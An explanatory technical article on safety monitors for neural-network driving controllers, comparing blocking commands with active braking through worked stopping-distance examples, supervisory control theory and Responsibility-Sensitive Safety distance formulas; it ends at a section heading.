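# Safety monitors on learned driving controllers: blocking a command and taking control

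## What a safety monitor does for a learned driving controller

A safety monitor is a separate, comparatively simple system that watches an automated car while another system drives it, and steps in before a hazard becomes a crash. The driving system follows the route and keeps to the lane, while the monitor is responsible only for safety. Any action the monitor takes to constrain the car is called an intervention. An intervention either prevents a change, such as an acceleration (an inhibition), or causes one, such as braking (an active intervention). Engineers used safety monitors in aircraft and mobile robots before they used them in cars. Monitors matter for cars now because neural networks do a growing share of the driving, and nobody has found a way to prove that such a network drives safely.

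### From steering commands to trajectories

A learned controller is a driving policy, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data or trial and error rather than rules a programmer wrote. The simplest kind converts a camera image into a steering angle. PilotNet, from 2016, was a controller of this kind. Its developers trained it on recordings of human drivers, and it then steered a car on real roads. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers the field's development since then. Imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded behaviour, still dominates. Reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, plays a smaller part.

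Most current research systems now output a trajectory, a series of points the car should pass through, instead of pedal or steering commands. A separate controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Researchers call these systems "end-to-end" because developers train the whole chain, from sensor data to plan, for the final driving task. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that build cars on end-to-end networks.

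A safety monitor's work is easier when the controller outputs a trajectory instead of a steering command. A command is hard to judge alone because its effect depends on the car's speed and on how the car responds. The monitor can lay a trajectory over a map of the road edges and obstacles and check it for collisions before the car follows it.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

The cheapest way to test a driving network is to replay recorded drives. The network receives the sensor data from a human's trip, proposes a trajectory at each moment, and scores better the closer it stays to the path the human took. Because the recording is fixed, the network's mistakes don't affect what it receives next, as they would on the road. A car that drifts off the path a human would have taken gets a view that was rare in its training data, responds a little worse, drifts further, and may end up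 off its route or in a collision. Guan and colleagues add that some networks do well in replay by relying more on the car's own motion than on what the sensors show of the road.

Simulation shows what happens after a controller makes a mistake, but its results hold only if the simulator behaves like the real world. Masson (2019) makes this point about robots in general in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS. Masson also notes that field trials are expensive, can be dangerous and cover only the situations that happen to arise in the time available.

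The robotaxi company Waymo has more evidence from very long field trials than most companies. *From the road* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, over 220 million driverless miles to March 2026. Waymo has since extended the count to 270 million miles. The analysis is the company's own, but it is substantial evidence. It is still thin for the rarest events. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without the event occurring, or about 470 million if it occurs once.

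Such a record also doesn't show how safe a learned controller is by itself, for two reasons. First, Waymo keeps retraining and redeploying its software, so the miles were driven by a succession of versions rather than the one on the road today. Second, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the network generates, so the safety record is that of the network and this layer combined.

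A mathematical proof of safety would remove the need to count miles, but none is available for networks of this size. Bansal, Yu and colleagues argue in *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022) that the networks used for perception and planning can offer only empirical or probabilistic assurance. Guan and colleagues, whose literature search ran to June 2026, still find that most published end-to-end work reports better benchmark results and no formal guarantees. They expect practical systems to need a mechanism that constrains or monitors the network while it drives. Their survey covers public research, so robotaxi companies may have evidence that they have not released. Waymo, one of those companies, agrees with the survey's conclusion. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios noted that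 the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo.

### A second, independent channel

A monitor makes the designer's proof easier, because the designer has to show only that a much smaller system catches the errors that lead to harm, not that the network never errs. Machin and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, describe the monitor as a separate safety channel that partially observes the system and can trigger actions to keep it safe.

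A safety monitor can be smaller than the driving controller because it has less to do. An object-detection network typically detects an object and classifies it, for example as a pedestrian or a truck, in one step, so a classification error can spoil the detection. The car needs only the detection to avoid a collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore use a classical algorithm in their safety layer, whose limits they had established in earlier work. It groups lidar points (distance measurements made with laser light) into obstacles without classifying them. The safety layer also has to bring the car only to a safe state, not to the end of its trip.

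The monitor's sensing, computing and actuation should be independent of the controller's, because even a simple monitor is of little use if it fails whenever the controller does.

A monitor most easily loses its independence from the controller when the two share sensing. If the monitor reads the controller's list of obstacles, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from it. Masson raises this objection to a 2012 robot monitor that shared the controller's view of the system and potentially its errors. Adding a second copy of the same network does not help, because both copies will misread the same image.

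According to Bansal and colleagues, the two channels can run on separate hardware, on separate groups of processor cores within one machine, or under a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several isolated ones. The isolation protects the monitor's timing as well as its results, because a crash or overload on the driving side must not delay the monitor.

The monitor needs a path to the brakes that does not run through the controller. Masson describes a design by Kane and Koopman (2013) that tries a gentle stop first, with a reliable hard stop as a backup. The gentle stop is part of the controller, so it is unavailable if the controller has failed.

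A monitor built into the driving software has more information and more ways to respond than an independent one, as Masson concedes. The independent monitor is valuable because it remains available when everything else has failed, though it can fail too. Machin and colleagues assume a fault-free safety channel with perfect sensors, and rely on redundancy and verification to make that assumption true. Their method shows whether the monitor's rules are right, but not whether the monitor works.

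Companies have adopted the two-channel idea, but it is harder to tell how independent the two channels are. NVIDIA says that the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end driving system with a parallel classical safety stack, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Waymo's validation layer is separate from the network that generates trajectories, but Waymo writes that the underlying model supplies objects and other signals for validation. If the layer depends on those alone, it could miss an obstacle that the model misses. Waymo does not describe any separate perception for the layer.

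### The names for such designs

Engineers in different fields arrived at similar designs and gave them different names. In the Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, a high-performance controller drives until a simple decision module finds the system approaching an unsafe state and switches to a safety controller. In a doer/checker design, the doer produces commands and the checker, built to a higher standard, can veto them. A safety bag, a term Masson cites from a 1991 paper, is an independent component that observes a system and intervenes when it deviates from safe behaviour. A safety filter receives every command and passes, alters or replaces it. Runtime assurance is the broad term. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) uses it for any architecture that lets an advanced controller operate under monitoring with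 a fallback ready. A shield makes a learned policy follow explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light or staying within the lane. Other terms include safety kernel, safety manager and emergency layer, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

All of these designs rely on the smaller part for safety. The larger part may be wrong, and the car stays safe as long as the smaller part detects the danger in time and can override the larger one. The designs differ in what the smaller part must be able to do. The original Simplex design requires a safety controller that can do the whole task, and Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had managed this for road driving without more or less duplicating the driving software.

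### Invariants and warning states

A monitor needs an exact statement of what it must prevent. A safety invariant is a condition that must always hold to prevent harm to people. Masson writes it as a logical formula over quantities the monitor can observe, such as *v* < *v*max for a speed limit.

Engineers derive invariants from a hazard analysis, but not every hazard yields one. For a robot that checks the lights along airport runways, Masson's team examined 1,623 possible deviations from normal operation and identified ten serious hazards. The monitor could address four: excessive speed, losing track of the robot's position, entry into a forbidden zone, and collision. The other six had to be addressed through operating rules and the robot's mechanical structure.

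A monitor protects only the properties its invariants describe. Tsai and Hariri showed this in simulated highway driving, where they corrupted the high-level commands so that the car skipped checkpoints or entered restricted areas without necessarily hitting anything. A Simplex-type monitor that checked only for dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor.

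The invariant sorts the states the monitor can observe into safe, warning and catastrophic states. A state that violates the invariant is catastrophic, and Masson treats it as irreversible because braking cannot undo a collision. The monitor intervenes in warning states, where no harm has happened yet but a catastrophic state can follow directly.

The gap between a car and an obstacle can be represented as a point on a line, with the catastrophic state at zero. The warning states form a band next to zero that is wider at high speed than at low speed, and all states beyond the band are safe. Because the gap shrinks continuously, a car that starts in the safe region has to pass through the warning band before reaching zero.

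The same holds for any invariant. In any sequence of states that begins in safety and ends in catastrophe, the state just before the first catastrophic one is by definition a warning state, because a catastrophe follows directly from it. Every such sequence therefore passes through a warning state, regardless of what the controller does or why, so the monitor can work without a model of how the network fails.

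However, the argument applies only to what the monitor observes. If a monitor measures ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m between measurements, so the monitor could miss a band 1 m wide. Hidden obstacles are a harder problem. A child who runs out from behind a parked van can cut the observed gap from 60 m to 8 m from one measurement to the next. By the definition above, driving fast past the van was already a warning state, but a monitor that measures only the gap to visible obstacles cannot recognise it.

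### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane when its learned controller fails to detect the obstacle and commands a mild acceleration. Bansal and colleagues found that failures to detect an obstacle are a recurring pattern in real collisions. The figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
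| Speed of the car | 20 m/s |
| Acceleration that the controller commands | +1 m/s² |
| Time from the monitor's decision until its intervention takes effect | 0.3 s |
| Assured braking | 6 m/s² |
| Deceleration when the car coasts | 0.3 m/s² |

"Assured" braking is the deceleration the designer can rely on, not the best the brakes can achieve on a good surface. The invariant is that the gap to the obstacle stays above zero.

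If the gap is 60 m and nothing intervenes, the car hits the obstacle after 2.8 s at almost 23 m/s. If the monitor intervenes, the car still follows the controller's command for the first 0.3 s, covering 6 m and gaining 0.3 m/s. After that, a monitor that only blocks the acceleration command leaves the car coasting, while one that applies the brakes slows it twenty times as hard as coasting does.

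## Deciding whether the monitor should block or act

Blocking a command is the milder intervention. The car continues its trip, and a monitor that only blocks needs no control over the brakes or steering. Braking disrupts the trip and, when unnecessary, can cause a rear-end crash. A designer therefore has good reason to block wherever blocking is enough. It isn't enough in the example of the stationary obstacle, but other hazards are harder to judge.

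### Inhibitions and actions

In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, Machin and colleagues sort interventions by their effect on the system's state. An inhibition prevents a change of state, such as by locking the wheels of a stationary robot, while an action triggers one, such as by applying the emergency brake. An action also prevents some changes, since a robot cannot speed up while it is braking.

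Each intervention has a precondition, which describes the states in which the monitor may use it. The monitor may lock the wheels only if the robot is stationary, and it may refuse a lane change only before the car begins it. If the car is halfway across the line, refusing the rest of the lane change leaves the car straddling two lanes. Machin and colleagues therefore check every set of rules for what they call validity, meaning that no rule triggers an intervention whose precondition is false.

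They also assume that an inhibition takes effect immediately, while an action may take time, so the designer adds a margin to cover the delay. In a car, both take time. The 0.3 s delay in the running example applies both to blocking a command and to braking.

### The robot with an arm

Machin's team worked out the two definitions on a factory robot that carries boxes of parts among human workers. It has a wheeled base and a jointed arm. The distance sensor protects only the base, so an arm that sticks out can hit someone while the robot drives. The robot may therefore move with its arm out only at speeds below a low limit, *V*₀. The invariant is *v* < *V*₀ or *a* = true, where *v* is the robot's speed and *a* is true while the arm is above the base.

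The monitor has to step in before the robot reaches *V*₀, so the designer sets a margin *m* below that speed. The arm's position has no margin, because the monitor can observe only whether the arm is above the base. Three speed bands and two arm positions make six states, and the monitor's rules for them are as follows.

| Speed | Arm above the base | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below *V*₀ − *m* | No intervention | No intervention |
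| From *V*₀ − *m* to *V*₀ | Block the arm from extending | Brake |
| *V*₀ or more | Block the arm from extending | Catastrophic state |

In the middle band, the robot would still have to speed up before anyone was in danger. The monitor blocks there because the model lets the speed and the arm position change in the same step, so the robot could go straight from that state to the catastrophic one.

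Braking would also have kept the robot safe in the two states where the monitor blocks the arm. Masson later used braking as the only intervention for the same invariant, and classed the result as safe but not permissive. As the table shows, a monitor that couldn't block the arm would have to brake whenever the robot came close to *V*₀, even with the arm folded, so the robot could never exceed *V*₀.

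Once the arm is out, blocking it achieves nothing, so the monitor brakes. In the model, blocking further acceleration would also have worked, and the robot could have kept driving at the same speed. Machin's team did not give the monitor that option in this example. On a real robot, the value of blocking acceleration would depend on whether the robot can gain speed without a command to accelerate, for instance on a ramp.

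An engineer can find such rules by inspection when the model has only six states. A program can search for them in larger models, as *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) did for a mobile robot with an arm.

### What each intervention takes away

The model numbers the speed bands 0, 1 and 2 and allows the speed to stay in its band or move to a neighbouring one. Machin and colleagues then write the two interventions on speed as constraints on the next band, next(*v*):

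- blocking acceleration: next(*v*) ≠ *v* + 1
- braking: next(*v*) = *v* − 1, or 0 if *v* is already 0

From band 1, a robot without a monitor can go to band 0, 1 or 2. If the monitor blocks acceleration, the robot can go only to band 0 or 1, and if the monitor brakes, the robot can go only to band 0.

The model starts from everything the robot can physically do, so blocking and braking can only remove possibilities. While the robot is moving, braking removes everything that blocking removes, and it also removes the option of staying in the same band. Braking is therefore never less safe than blocking in this model.

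It reduces permissiveness, which Machin's team measures with three tests on each harmless state. The robot must be able to reach the state from its starting point, return to it from any other state it can reach, and stay there as long as it likes. A state where the monitor takes an action fails the last test, because the robot can pass through it but cannot work in it. The arm robot loses only one state of little use this way, which the team accepts. A car could lose much more. If its monitor braked within 60 m of anything stationary near its path, the car could not drive down a street of parked cars at a normal speed.

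The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, which could be a tenth of a second or a minute. In the model, braking lowers the speed by one band whether or not the brakes would work in time, so a designer who has found a safe set of rules still has to calculate the timing for the real vehicle. Machin's team makes the same point about the brakes, which the designer must size for the steepest slope and the strongest motor torque the robot can meet.

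### A test for the designer

By these definitions, blocking a command is enough only if the invariant still holds afterward, whatever other commands the controller sends, however other road users move, and whatever the car does when it receives no command.

Blocking the command is enough if there is a set of states *W* that contains the car's present state, contains no state that violates the invariant, and is closed while the block is in force, meaning that every state that can follow a state in *W* is also in *W*. The set must be closed because checking only the next moment proves very little. A car coasting towards an obstacle 60 m away is still 58 m away a tenth of a second later, and it passes a one-step check at every measurement until just before it crashes.

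In the running example, the monitor blocks the command to accelerate, and the car coasts. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. From 20 m/s, the car needs 400/0.6, or about 667 m, if it coasts and slows at 0.3 m/s², and 400/12, or about 33 m, with the assured braking of 6 m/s². The car keeps moving and gains a little speed before the intervention takes effect, which adds about 7 m to the braking distance and about 26 m to the coasting distance.

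With 60 m to the obstacle, the car that brakes stops almost 20 m short of it. The car that coasts hits it after 3 s at about 19.5 m/s. Without any intervention, the car would have hit it at almost 23 m/s, so blocking reduces the energy of the crash by roughly a quarter. That reduction is worthwhile, but it doesn't keep the invariant. To prevent the crash by blocking alone, the monitor would have to detect the obstacle from about 700 m away, which is probably further than the sensors on most cars can reliably detect an object in the lane.

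These results depend on the default, which is what the car does when the monitor blocks a command. Coasting is only one possible default, so the table compares five. It uses illustrative values and leaves out the delay.

| What the car does after the block | Acceleration | Distance to standstill from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps following the last command the monitor accepted | +0.5 m/s² | Does not stop |
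| Holds its speed | 0 | Does not stop |
| Coasts | −0.3 m/s² | 667 m |
| Slows through its electric motor, which acts as a generator | −1.5 m/s² | 133 m |
| Applies the assured braking | −6 m/s² | 33 m |

Writing "reject the command" in a specification therefore does not define what the car will do. Designers can easily make the mistake in the top row, because software often keeps the last valid value when a new one fails to arrive. If the controller outputs trajectories, the same default makes the car keep following the last trajectory the monitor accepted. If that trajectory covers 3 s, a car at 20 m/s may travel 60 m without responding to any newer sensor data.

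In the bottom row, the monitor only rejects a command, but the car brakes hard as a result. This is an action by Machin's definitions because the car's state changes. The kind of intervention therefore depends on its effect on the car, not on what the operation is called in the software.

Blocking easily passes the test when the car is already in a safe state and stays there by default. If a car is waiting at a junction while traffic is crossing, the monitor can block a command to pull out, provided that the brakes hold the car where it is. If a car is in a clear lane, the monitor can block a command to move into an occupied one. In both cases, the hazard can arise only through the blocked command.

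Machin's team met the opposite situation with the same factory robot. The robot also carries boxes on its base, and with a box aboard it must stay below a lower speed limit so that the box doesn't slide off. The monitor could brake, but it could not stop a box from arriving. An automatic search found no acceptable rules, since the only safe solution was to keep the robot below the lower limit even when it was empty. The team assumed that only the robot's own gripper would place boxes on the base, and gave the monitor the option of blocking the gripper. The search then found 32 solutions. All of them used braking, and all but one also blocked the gripper. Because of the assumption, none of them covers a worker who puts a box on the robot by hand.

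### Cases where the distinction is less obvious

Suppose the car approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s and the controller asks to change lane while another vehicle is alongside. Blocking the command prevents the side collision but leaves the car heading for the obstacle, so the block keeps one invariant while the car goes on to violate another. The monitor must also brake. If the obstacle is 60 m away, blocking and braking together keep both invariants, because the car can stop in about 40 m, including the delay. At 30 m, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s, and no combination of blocking and braking keeps both invariants. Machin and colleagues derive the rules for each invariant separately, then merge the models to look for conflicts, such as one rule braking while another accelerates. Blocking a lane change and braking do not conflict in that sense, so the pair would pass the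 check. Whether the car brakes early enough again depends on timing, which the model does not include.

Hills cause a different problem, because many designs would block acceleration by cutting the motor's torque. On a 6% descent, gravity adds about 0.6 m/s², twice what the coasting car loses to drag and friction. The car therefore gains speed without any torque, and would reach an obstacle 60 m away at almost 21 m/s. With the figures used here, a coasting car gains speed on any descent steeper than about 3%. Uphill, cutting the torque just as the car moves off may let it roll back into the vehicle behind.

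In Machin's model, blocking acceleration guarantees that the speed does not rise. A torque cut guarantees this only on roads that are level, uphill or gently downhill, so its precondition should include the slope. On a steeper descent, the monitor has to brake lightly to keep the speed constant. This still counts as an inhibition because it prevents a change of state, but it requires the same access to the brakes as an active intervention, so a designer cannot avoid building that access by choosing to block.

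A monitor can also block a command to brake. Developers might want this for a controller that sometimes brakes hard for no reason while a truck follows close behind. Blocking the brakes is an inhibition, but it is more dangerous than most actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the controller is right to brake for an obstacle 60 m ahead. The car needs 33 m to stop and covers the other 27 m in 1.3 s, so if the block lasts any longer, the car cannot stop in time. The monitor may therefore block braking only when its own sensors show that the road ahead is clear. Refusing a command is safe only when the command was not needed, although engineers sometimes treat a refusal as safe by nature.

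Finally, a monitor can block so many commands that only hard braking is left. Formally it has only forbidden commands, but the effect is an action, because the car can no longer stay at its present speed. Machin's constraint for braking has exactly this form, removing every next state except the slower one. In practice, this differs from the monitor applying the brakes itself, which slows the car whatever the controller does. If the monitor only restricts the permitted commands, the controller still has to send the braking command, and it won't if its software has crashed. Restricting commands is therefore as good as braking only if the car brakes by default when no command arrives.

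The field's terms don't clearly separate blocking a command from taking control. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses "inhibitory control" to mean replacing the controller's command with the nearest safe command. The term comes from psychology, where it means inhibiting a habitual response in order to choose a better one. If the controller asks for +1 m/s² and only braking at −6 m/s² or harder is safe, such a system outputs −6 m/s². Under the definitions used here, that is an active intervention, as are many of the corrections made by filters that adjust a command by degrees.

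### Disabling events and forcing them

Control theorists have studied the same distinction since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, describe a machine by the sequences of events it can produce and ask which of those sequences a supervisor can restrict it to. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) sets out the theory at length. The supervisor can only disable events. It can disable controllable events at any time but has no influence over uncontrollable ones, such as the breakdown of a machine. The machine determines which of the enabled events happens.

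Let *L* be the set of all sequences the machine can produce, *K* the set of those the designer allows, including their beginnings, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. The designer's wish is called controllable if

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

In words, if an uncontrollable event could follow an allowed sequence, the longer sequence must be allowed too. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can achieve exactly the behaviour *K* if and only if this condition holds. The condition expresses the designer's test in another notation, namely that once the supervisor has disabled everything it can, whatever may still happen must be acceptable.

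If *K* fails the condition, it always has a largest part that passes, though that part may be empty. The supervisor achieves that part by intervening earlier. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze, where the supervisor can shut every door except one and must never let the two animals into the same room. In their solution, the supervisor shuts the mouse in as soon as the cat leaves its starting room, or shuts the cat in if the mouse leaves first.

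For a rolling car, "the gap shrinks by another metre" is an uncontrollable event, so a supervisor that can only disable acceleration cannot prevent it. The supervisor has to disable acceleration while the car can still coast to a stop before the obstacle. At 20 m/s, that means acting more than 667 m away. If it can't detect the obstacle from that distance, it has to keep the car below 20 m/s.

Also in 1987, *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* (Golaszewski and Ramadge) extended the model to let the controller force events as well. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) developed the idea into a full theory. A forced event happens ahead of all others, including uncontrollable ones. Some events can be forced but not disabled. In the 2024 paper's example, a controller can order an aircraft to land within 15 minutes but cannot prevent it from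 landing eventually.

Forcing weakens the condition on *K*. After every allowed sequence, either *K* must allow every uncontrollable event that could come next, as before, or the supervisor must be able to force some event that keeps the machine within *K*, with *K* containing only forced continuations at that point. Reniers and Cai prove that, when the machine must also remain able to complete its tasks, a supervisor for *K* exists if and only if this condition holds.

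In Reniers and Cai's production-line example, machine 1 makes parts, machine 2 processes them, and there is room for one part in between. A supervisor cannot stop machine 1 from finishing a part it has started. If the supervisor can only disable events, it must keep machine 1 idle while a part is waiting, since the next part would have nowhere to go. If it can also force machine 2 to start, it can let machine 1 begin right away, because it can clear the space before the next part is finished. In their examples, forcing allows behaviour that disabling alone must forbid, and they expect this to hold generally.

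This result is compatible with Machin's finding that actions reduce permissiveness, because the two concern different effects. When the monitor takes an action in a given state, the car cannot remain in that state. Having the action available, however, lets the monitor wait longer before it intervenes. A monitor that can brake does not have to intervene until the obstacle is perhaps 40 m away, while one that can only block has to restrict the car for hundreds of metres. For obstacles on the road, the permissiveness gained by waiting is much greater than the permissiveness lost by acting. In the robot-arm example, the monitor that could both block and act also did better than the monitor that could do only one.

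Forcing an event is useful only if that event is itself safe. Reniers and Cai's algorithm for constructing a supervisor therefore tracks the states in which it relies on forcing, and marks one as bad if every event it could force there turns out to lead to a bad state. Suppose one rule relies on hard braking for obstacles and another forbids hard braking when a truck is close behind. Both rules pass when checked separately, but together they leave the car with no safe option if an obstacle and a truck appear at the same time. The monitor has to prevent that situation in advance, for example by keeping a longer gap ahead whenever a vehicle is following closely.

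Imperfect sensors make forcing harder still. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) consider a supervisor that cannot tell some histories apart, so it must make the same decision for all of them. Forcing an event to avert danger in one history also prevents harmless events in another that looks identical. A monitor whose sensors cannot distinguish a steel plate on the road from a sheet of plastic has to brake for both or for neither. For forcing without disabling, Tong and Cai prove that a single most permissive supervisor generally doesn't exist in this setting. The designer may then have two safe designs, each allowing something the other prevents, with no ranking between them in the theory.

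### Suppressing actions and inserting them

Computer scientists have a parallel theory for monitors on software. The monitor sits between a program and its surroundings and edits the program's actions before they reach them. It can suppress an action or insert one that the program did not produce. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can do both. Such a monitor can replace an action by suppressing it and inserting another.

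Aceto, Cassar and colleagues give an example of suppression in *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*. A server should never answer twice in a row, but a faulty version sometimes does. Their monitor lets the first answer through, then suppresses the second and everything the server does after it. The rule then holds because the server, in effect, produces no more output.

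A monitor that can only suppress actions cannot enforce a rule that something must happen. If every request needs an answer and the server produces none, the monitor has nothing to suppress and would have to insert an answer itself. Working out a correct answer is much more demanding than recognising a wrong one. An edit automaton can also hold back a doubtful action and insert it later, once the program's next actions have shown that it was harmless. This delay may suit a payment system, but a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m for every second that the monitor holds back a command to brake.

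Suppression and disabling are closely related. In the same paper, Aceto and colleagues compare a program under a suppressing monitor with a version from which a design tool has already removed the bad behaviour, much as Ramadge and Wonham's method does. For the safety rules they consider, the two can produce the same sequences of actions. For this comparison, they assume that every action is controllable.

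In *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023) go further and treat a program's inputs as well as its outputs. They prove that monitors which only disable actions can enforce every safety property that can be written in a certain logic. "The car never hits an obstacle" is a safety property in the usual sense, because it requires that something bad never happens. A reader might conclude that a driving monitor only needs to block commands and never needs to apply the brakes itself.

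The conclusion fails because the theory counts only actions as violations, so a program that does nothing breaks no rule. A car keeps moving even when its controller sends no command, and the speed it already has can cause a collision. The monitor has no command to intercept in that case. Even for software, the paper notes a similar limit on inputs: the monitor can stop a program from accepting a message, but it can't control what data the surroundings put into that message.

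Timed versions of supervisory control represent driving more closely. As Reniers and Cai describe them, these models usually treat the passing of time as an event, often called a tick. The supervisor cannot disable a tick, but it can force another event to happen before it. In the car example, the supervisor has to force braking before the last tick at which the car still has room to stop.

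## Setting the condition that triggers an intervention

A monitor intervenes when its trigger condition is met, and it checks that condition against every new set of measurements. If the condition is met too late, the monitor can't prevent a crash. A trigger that fires too early, or for no reason, makes the car brake on a clear road, and developers tend to respond by delaying the monitor or switching it off.

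LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes the usual choice of intervention and timing as ad hoc. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* gives a more systematic procedure, with a robotic walking frame as its example. The designer starts from a risk analysis, finds each transition into a catastrophic state and places a safety margin before it. The distance to an obstacle, for example, allows such a margin. Some transitions don't, as with the arm position of Machin's factory robot, and the procedure has an alternative for those.

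### Time to collision

The simplest trigger for a car is a time to collision below a fixed value. The time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if neither speed changes, and it equals the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the running example it is 60/20, or 3 s. The monitor needs only the gap and the closing speed, and a radar can measure both.

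A fixed time threshold suits only one speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the delay and braking of the running example, a car at 20 m/s has to act about 2 s before impact. At 10 m/s, 1.2 s is enough, so a monitor set to 2 s intervenes too early in town. At 30 m/s the car needs almost 2.9 s, so the same monitor intervenes too late and the car hits the obstacle at more than 17 m/s.

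The time-to-collision test does worse in following traffic. If two cars drive at 20 m/s with 5 m between them, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the monitor doesn't intervene. If the front car then brakes hard, the car behind cannot avoid hitting it.

### The minimum safe distance

A distance test can allow for a car ahead that brakes. The best-known version belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. A distance is safe under RSS if the car behind can accelerate throughout its response time, then brake at its assured rate, and still not touch a car ahead that brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. In slightly shortened notation, the minimum is

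*d* = [ *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂) ]₊

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Speed of the car behind, which carries the monitor | 20 m/s |
| *v*₂ | Speed of the car or obstacle ahead | 0 or 15 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time | 0.3 s |
| *a* | Highest acceleration during the response time | 1 m/s² |
| *b*₁ | Assured braking of the car behind | 6 m/s² |
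| *b*₂ | Hardest reasonable braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |
| [ ]₊ | Replace a negative result with zero | |

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it responds, here 6.0 m. By then it has reached 20.3 m/s, and the third term gives its braking distance from that speed, 34.3 m. For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero, so the monitor must act about 40.4 m from the obstacle. A car ahead moving at 15 m/s would need 225/16, or 14.1 m, to stop, which lowers the threshold to about 26.3 m.

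Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the formula by finding when the gap is smallest. If the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind, the gap keeps shrinking from the moment their speeds are equal until both cars stop. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both. The proof fails if the car behind has the better brakes. For example, if the car and a truck ahead of it both travel at 20 m/s and the truck can brake at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero. The car needs about 0.8 m because it closes in on the truck before its own brakes take effect. In *Safe and Protected* (2026), Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues credit Sidorenko's team with formulas that handle both cases.

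The value for *b*₂ is a bound on reasonable behaviour rather than a physical limit, because RSS is meant to ensure that an automated car never *causes* an accident. A car ahead that hits a parked truck stops far more abruptly than its brakes allow. If it stops dead while the monitored car is 26.3 m behind, the monitored car hits it at about 13 m/s but is not to blame under RSS. A designer whose invariant is "no collision" could drop the last term and always require 40.4 m. However, in a line of traffic at 20 m/s, the RSS distance is only 15.4 m, and other drivers would be likely to cut in front of a car that kept more than twice that distance. Most designers will have to assume that the car ahead slows no faster than *b*₂, and they should state that assumption.

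Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both unsafe, so the monitor does not brake for every parked car. The sideways formula has the same structure, plus a small allowance for cars wandering within their lanes. For an oncoming car in the same lane, RSS adds the two stopping distances and so relies on the other driver to brake too. With the same delay, acceleration and braking for both cars, an oncoming car at 15 m/s raises the threshold to about 64 m.

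### What moves the threshold

Every number in the formula is uncertain, so the designer has to choose values on the unfavourable side. The table changes one assumption at a time, then several together. The wet-road figure is illustrative, and the car ahead is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² in every case.

| Assumption | Stationary obstacle | Car ahead at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 26.3 m |
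| Delay of 0.5 s | 45.1 m | 31.1 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 57.3 m | 43.2 m |
| Assured braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road | 57.6 m | 43.5 m |
| Sensor may overstate the gap by 2 m | 42.4 m | 28.3 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s, wet road and sensor error together | 64.7 m | 50.6 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 2.4 m to the stopping distance. This is more than the 2 m the car covers at 20 m/s, because the car also gains speed that the brakes must then remove. The delay has to include the interval between measurements, since the gap may cross the threshold just after a measurement. With all the changes, an obstacle that first becomes visible at 60 m is already too close.

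RSS allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, but the monitor must then detect which surface the car is on. If it can't, the designer must either use the wet-road parameters everywhere and accept earlier braking on dry roads, or reduce the car's speed.

A car's own protection mechanisms can also weaken braking by restricting an actuator when they detect early signs of a fault. If such a mechanism halved the assured braking to 3 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s would increase from 40 m to 75 m, and a car following at 50 m would have to brake suddenly. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore estimate when a protection mechanism will act and adjust the RSS parameters beforehand, so that the car can open the gap gradually. They prove that the adjusted rules keep the RSS guarantees and demonstrate the method in the driving simulator CARLA.

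### Leaving the states from which recovery is assured

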